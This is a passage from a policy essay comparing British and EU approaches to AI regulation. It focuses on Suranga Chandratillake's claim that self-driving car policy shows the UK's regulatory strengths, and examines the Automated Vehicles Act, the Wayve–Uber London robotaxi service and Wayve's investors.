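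The EU's timetable has also been uncertain. In early 2026 Burges Salmon advised companies to plan for both the original timetable and a delayed one, because parts of the original might take effect before the delay became law. Companies that prepared on time for August 2026 spent money 16 months before they had to, while those that bet on a delay benefited. But the content of the EU duties was largely known throughout, whereas in Britain it was still unclear in 2026 whether model developers would have any duties at all.

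Cost is the better argument for the British approach. In 2021 the Commission estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a high-risk system worth about €170,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of between 5% and 9% of the price. But a study for the Commission put the cost of a quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000 for a company that had none. A large software firm probably has one already. For the small developer in the hiring example, it could cost more than the first sale brings in. The EU replies that the smallest firms may use a simplified system, and the Omnibus proposal included further relief on documentation for small and medium-sized companies. These cost figures are forecasts, since no one has yet had to comply with the high-risk duties.

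Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a private member's bill in 2023 to create a central AI authority, and brought it back after the 2024 election. At a conference in May 2025, he called the choice between regulation and innovation a "false dichotomy" and said that "right-size regulation" was good for innovators and investors as well as citizens (Hogg, 2025, *‘Complete nonsense’ to choose between AI innovation and regulation*). The White Paper partly supports his view, stating that clear rules can support investment. Narayan told the committee that he looked for overlaps between safety and growth more than for trade-offs.

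Holmes is right that the two need not conflict, but "right-size" doesn't specify how much a small company should have to do before it sells anything. Britain's lighter rules save such a company money only while it sells at home. The EU Act covers any developer that puts a system on the EU market, wherever it is based, so a British company that sells hiring software to customers in Paris will still need the documents, logs and CE mark.

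## Chandratillake's case for British regulation and the self-driving example

Chandratillake's only known public comment on how Britain regulates AI is about self-driving cars, and the written record of it is one line in a publisher's summary. He apparently thinks Britain has handled them very well. There is a decent case for that view, but the law requires companies to get official approval before their cars drive themselves, so the example is a better argument for regulating AI sector by sector than for light regulation, which it supports poorly. He also stands to profit if the policy succeeds, because his firm, Balderton, has invested in the self-driving company Wayve.

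### What he has said

The comment comes from a podcast of November 2024, just after the Labour government's first Budget. UKTN's *Why more unicorns shouldn’t be Britain’s end goal*, which introduces the episode, says he discussed why "autonomous vehicle policy is the perfect example of the UK's regulatory strengths". The wording is UKTN's, not a quotation from him, and the page gives neither his reasons nor a transcript. He may have had in mind the Automated Vehicles Act, which became law that May, or the road trials that came before it. He may still have been on the CST, since London Tech Week's *Suranga Chandratillake* page dates his membership from 2017 to 2024, but UKTN introduced him only as a partner at Balderton.

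A longer interview from March 2023, London South East's *Investing Matters Podcast, Episode 38, Suranga Chandratillake*, covers AI from an investor's point of view. Chandratillake thought generative AI could open a huge market in boring, repetitive and expensive tasks. He said nobody knew whether the profits would go to the underlying platforms or to the applications built on them. He had his own theory but didn't think anyone's was worth much yet. He did not say how governments should regulate the technology.

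Two other remarks in that interview touch on the role of government. Silicon Valley Bank had just collapsed, and he praised the British and American authorities, who "moved incredibly quickly" to contain the damage. He complained to Sifted that year about how slowly the government usually moves, but rescuing a bank is very different from introducing a visa. He also said ministers could have blocked the sale of the chip designer Arm to a foreign buyer, but he would rather have had a stock market that valued Arm properly and gave it a reason to stay public. He seems to prefer improving the stock market to giving ministers a veto, at least for takeovers.

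Sifted's *Suranga Chandratillake* page lists a fireside talk at its summit on 8 October 2025, but its write-up of the stage hosting the talk, *How AI changed the seed round* (2025), does not quote him. There appears to be no published statement in which he compares British AI rules with the EU's or says what Britain should do about general-purpose models.

### How the Automated Vehicles Act works

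The Act requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make the roads safer overall. This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

A company then applies for authorisation. It has to satisfy the government that the car can drive itself safely and legally, with nobody watching the road, in the places and conditions that the authorisation covers. A car might qualify only for motorways. Under the Act, each authorised vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that is responsible for how the vehicle drives for as long as the authorisation lasts. This will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer, and it must have a good reputation and sound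 finances.

Responsibility therefore moves away from the person in the driver's seat. The police cannot prosecute that person if the car speeds or runs a red light while driving itself. The person must still take over when the car gives proper warning, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. The regulator can instead fine the company, order it to fix a fault or suspend the authorisation. A company that hides safety information from the regulator, or gives it false information, commits a crime.

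An earlier law, from 2018, governs compensation. Someone injured by a car that was driving itself claims from the car's insurer, so they don't have to work out whom to sue. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The law firm Skadden (2026) notes that liability could shift from the driver to the manufacturer, the software supplier or even the infrastructure provider.

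If nobody in the car is in charge of it, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with problems such as breakdowns. Companies that want to run a service like a taxi or bus can apply for a separate passenger permit, which replaces the ordinary taxi, private hire or bus licence. The Act also provides for inspectors to investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles. Like air accident investigators, they look for causes and do not assign blame.

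### The timetable so far

Most of this regulatory system is not yet operating. When the Act passed, Auto Express reported claims that self-driving cars could be on British roads within two years. The government then planned commercial pilots for late 2027, but the Transport Secretary, Heidi Alexander, brought them forward to spring 2026, according to *Wayve and Uber plan London robotaxi launch* (Bellan, 2025). The passenger permit scheme opened on 15 May 2026, and the Act is due to be fully implemented in the second half of 2027.

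Wayve and Uber began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026, but outside the new scheme. The Next Web's *Britain built a legal route to driverless taxis in May* reports that Transport for London (TfL) licensed their 15 cars as private hire vehicles. A licensed driver must therefore sit at the wheel, ready to intervene, and is legally responsible for the whole journey. At that point no operator had completed even the first stage of the permit process in London. Uber's head of autonomous mobility, Sarfraz Maredia, said the process of getting approval to remove the driver was "still playing out", according to the Associated Press's *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026).

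The Next Web reasonably considers this choice defensible, because Wayve gains a record with real passengers that will help with a later permit application. But Britain's first commercial robotaxi service therefore runs under ordinary private hire rules, and so far it provides almost no evidence of whether the Act works.

TfL could still block services in London that the national government supports. The government grants the permits, but it needs TfL's consent for services in the city, and by October TfL had not said when it would publish guidance on how it will decide. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) doubted that safety results from American cities would carry over to London's roads. Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there, had questioned the operators' safety claims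 in his evidence. The committee was also unhappy that the cars on trial could not take wheelchairs, and it heard of awkward encounters with the emergency services. It wanted the government to hand the licensing power to TfL.

### A strict law for one sector

The Automated Vehicles Act is hard to call light regulation. A self-driving company must convince the government that its cars meet the required standard before they drive themselves, and must keep meeting it afterwards, whereas a British company needs no one's permission to sell software that ranks job applicants. In this respect the Act is stricter than the EU AI Act is on hiring software, whose developers will be able to declare their own compliance.

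The Act supports regulation by sector. It centres on matters specific to roads, such as traffic offences, motor insurance and the benchmark of a competent driver. A general AI law could not easily have settled who is to blame when a driverless car jumps a red light.

However, the pro-innovation approach relied first on regulators' existing powers, which were not enough for self-driving cars. The Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, which advise on law reform, reviewed the subject for more than three years before recommending a new system in January 2022. The government did not introduce a Bill until November 2023, and Parliament passed it about six months later. The Act is consistent with the policy, since the White Paper allowed for new laws in particular fields, but producing it took far more work than asking regulators to follow five principles.

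Cars are also unusually easy to regulate. People broadly agree on what counts as a crash, the software can be compared with human drivers, and governments have licensed vehicles and drivers for about a century. A general-purpose model that writes software, gives medical advice and drafts contracts has no equivalent of the careful and competent driver. The Act supports Chandratillake's claim fairly well if he meant that companies benefit from clear rules written by people who know the field, but he would need harder examples if he meant that Britain regulates AI well in general.

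Some academics would defend the slow timetable. Hind (2024) argues in *A future for autonomous vehicles in the UK* for introducing the vehicles incrementally under the Act, because robotaxis have had a troubled rollout in the United States since 2020 and the "move fast and break things" habits of big technology firms pose wider social risks. By that standard, a year or two of supervised taxis is not a failure, but it doesn't make British regulation nimble.

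### Germany and the EU

Fisher, a Wayve executive, made a stronger claim for Britain, saying that the UK was the first country to set up national rules for self-driving vehicles, according to City AM's *Wayve* report. That is doubtful, because Germany passed a national law in 2021, three years before Britain.

The German law allows driverless vehicles in defined operating areas. The federal motor transport authority approves the vehicle, and state authorities approve its operating area. The vehicle's keeper must appoint a "technical supervisor", who can shut the vehicle down remotely or clear it to make a manoeuvre but doesn't have to watch it all the time. The keeper and the keeper's insurer remain liable for accidents, much as they are for ordinary cars. Britain has gone further in making one company answerable to a regulator for how the car drives.

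EU rules adopted in 2022 let manufacturers get approval for fully automated vehicles, but capped it at 1,500 cars of each type a year. The approval covers the vehicle, while each country decides where it may drive and who is liable. A company therefore has to deal with both EU and national law, and probably with several national laws if it expands. Britain's single Act, covering approval, prosecution and investigation, is simpler in that respect, which is probably the best argument for Chandratillake's view.

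Like Britain, the EU regulates self-driving cars by sector. Skadden suggests that many autonomous driving systems could count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, but the Act exempts vehicles that come under the EU's own approval rules from nearly all of its direct duties. It instead requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when writing new vehicle rules. Britain and the EU differ a great deal on hiring software and general-purpose models, but much less on Chandratillake's example.

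Neither system had produced a driverless taxi service by October 2026, when the London Assembly Transport Committee wrote that none had yet launched anywhere in Europe. Several American and Chinese cities already had such services. The United States has no national equivalent of the British Act and leaves much of the decision to individual states, so a comprehensive national law is clearly not necessary to get the cars on the road. It may still be a good way to make them safe, or to settle who pays when they cause harm.

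### What Wayve's funding can show

In May 2024 Wayve raised $1.05 billion from SoftBank, Nvidia and Microsoft. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said the investment showed that a pro-innovation approach to regulation works, according to Computer Weekly's *Government jumps on Wayve self-drive funding boost*. Wayve has since raised roughly $1.5 billion more at a valuation of about $8.6 billion.

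Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, gave the government's claim some support when he spoke to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 29 October 2024. He said the Automated Vehicles Act had been "quite meaningful in our investors' ability to back us in the UK", according to the transcript of the committee's *Scaling up* (2024) inquiry. This makes sense, because Wayve had not yet shipped a product and expected to need a few more years, and an investor in such a company wants to know that the product will be legal. Investors put in the 2024 money shortly before the Bill became law, but they could see that it was going to pass.

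The other evidence from that hearing makes the funding look much less like an endorsement of British policy. Most of Wayve's capital came from markets such as Japan and the United States, and Kendall said it had carmaker customers in those two countries and Germany, so investors were buying a share of a global business. James Wise, a partner at Balderton, told the hearing that in most cases anyone who showed "any kind of competence in AI" would not struggle to raise money. If so, Wayve might well have raised a large sum under quite different rules.

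S&P Global lists Baillie Gifford, Microsoft and others among Wayve's investors up to its second major round, and notes that this group had also invested in companies such as Nuro, Aurora and Pony.ai. Those companies grew up under American and Chinese rules. A funding round reflects what investors expect to earn, not whether the cars are safe, whether the Act's standard is right or whether the public gains.

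Chandratillake has a direct financial interest in Wayve. Balderton backed the company in its Series A, an early funding round. He explained in the London South East interview that Balderton's partners share profits evenly, whichever of them found the company, so he would gain from Wayve's success even if he had never worked on the investment. He may still be right, and an investor in the field may know its rules better than most commentators do. But neither his praise for the policy nor Wayve's is independent evidence that it works.

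### What Kendall and Wise told the Lords

Kendall is much more explicit about regulation than Chandratillake has been. He told the Communications and Digital Committee that the government's sector-specific position on AI was "spot on", because regulators could consider the particular outcomes and risks of healthcare or driving. Above all, he wanted the government to keep that position without "flip-flopping". He had reason to worry about sudden changes, because the government had recently cut a tax credit for research and then partly reversed the cut, which he said changed Wayve's cash flow by tens of millions of pounds a year.

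He was less flattering about how Britain got there. Wayve pushed for the Act for five or six years. He said that when Wayve was a start-up in a Cambridge garage, getting the government to make self-driving cars legal was "an impossible task". He also complained that Germany and Japan agree a position with their industries before international talks on vehicle rules, whereas Wayve found out Britain's position in the meeting itself.

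By the end of the process, Wayve had considerable access to government. Auto Express reports that the government regularly consulted the company in the run-up to the Act. In May 2026 the two signed an agreement under which Wayve will share what it learns from trials, partly to inform future regulations and standards, according to the UK government's *Government and Wayve sign partnership to accelerate Britain’s self driving future*. Regulators need that information, and few other British companies could supply it. But they will also need evidence from people who don't profit from the outcome, such as accident investigators and Wayve's competitors.

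Wise spoke about regulation mainly in connection with copyright, where the law on training generative AI was unsettled. He thought Britain's position, "while a little vague at times", had helped it attract talent from Europe. The uncertainty led to legal fees and sometimes delayed investments, but he did not regard it as a major problem, because the best entrepreneurs would find their way through. Kendall, by contrast, wanted a clear law and a stable policy, which matter more to a company whose product needs legal permission to exist.

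Wise was speaking as a partner at Balderton, and Chandratillake may or may not agree with him. Wise already sat on a government advisory board at the time and has since become chair of the Sovereign AI Unit, a £500 million government initiative that invests in AI companies, according to Sifted's *James Wise on why the Sovereign AI Unit criticism is wrong*.
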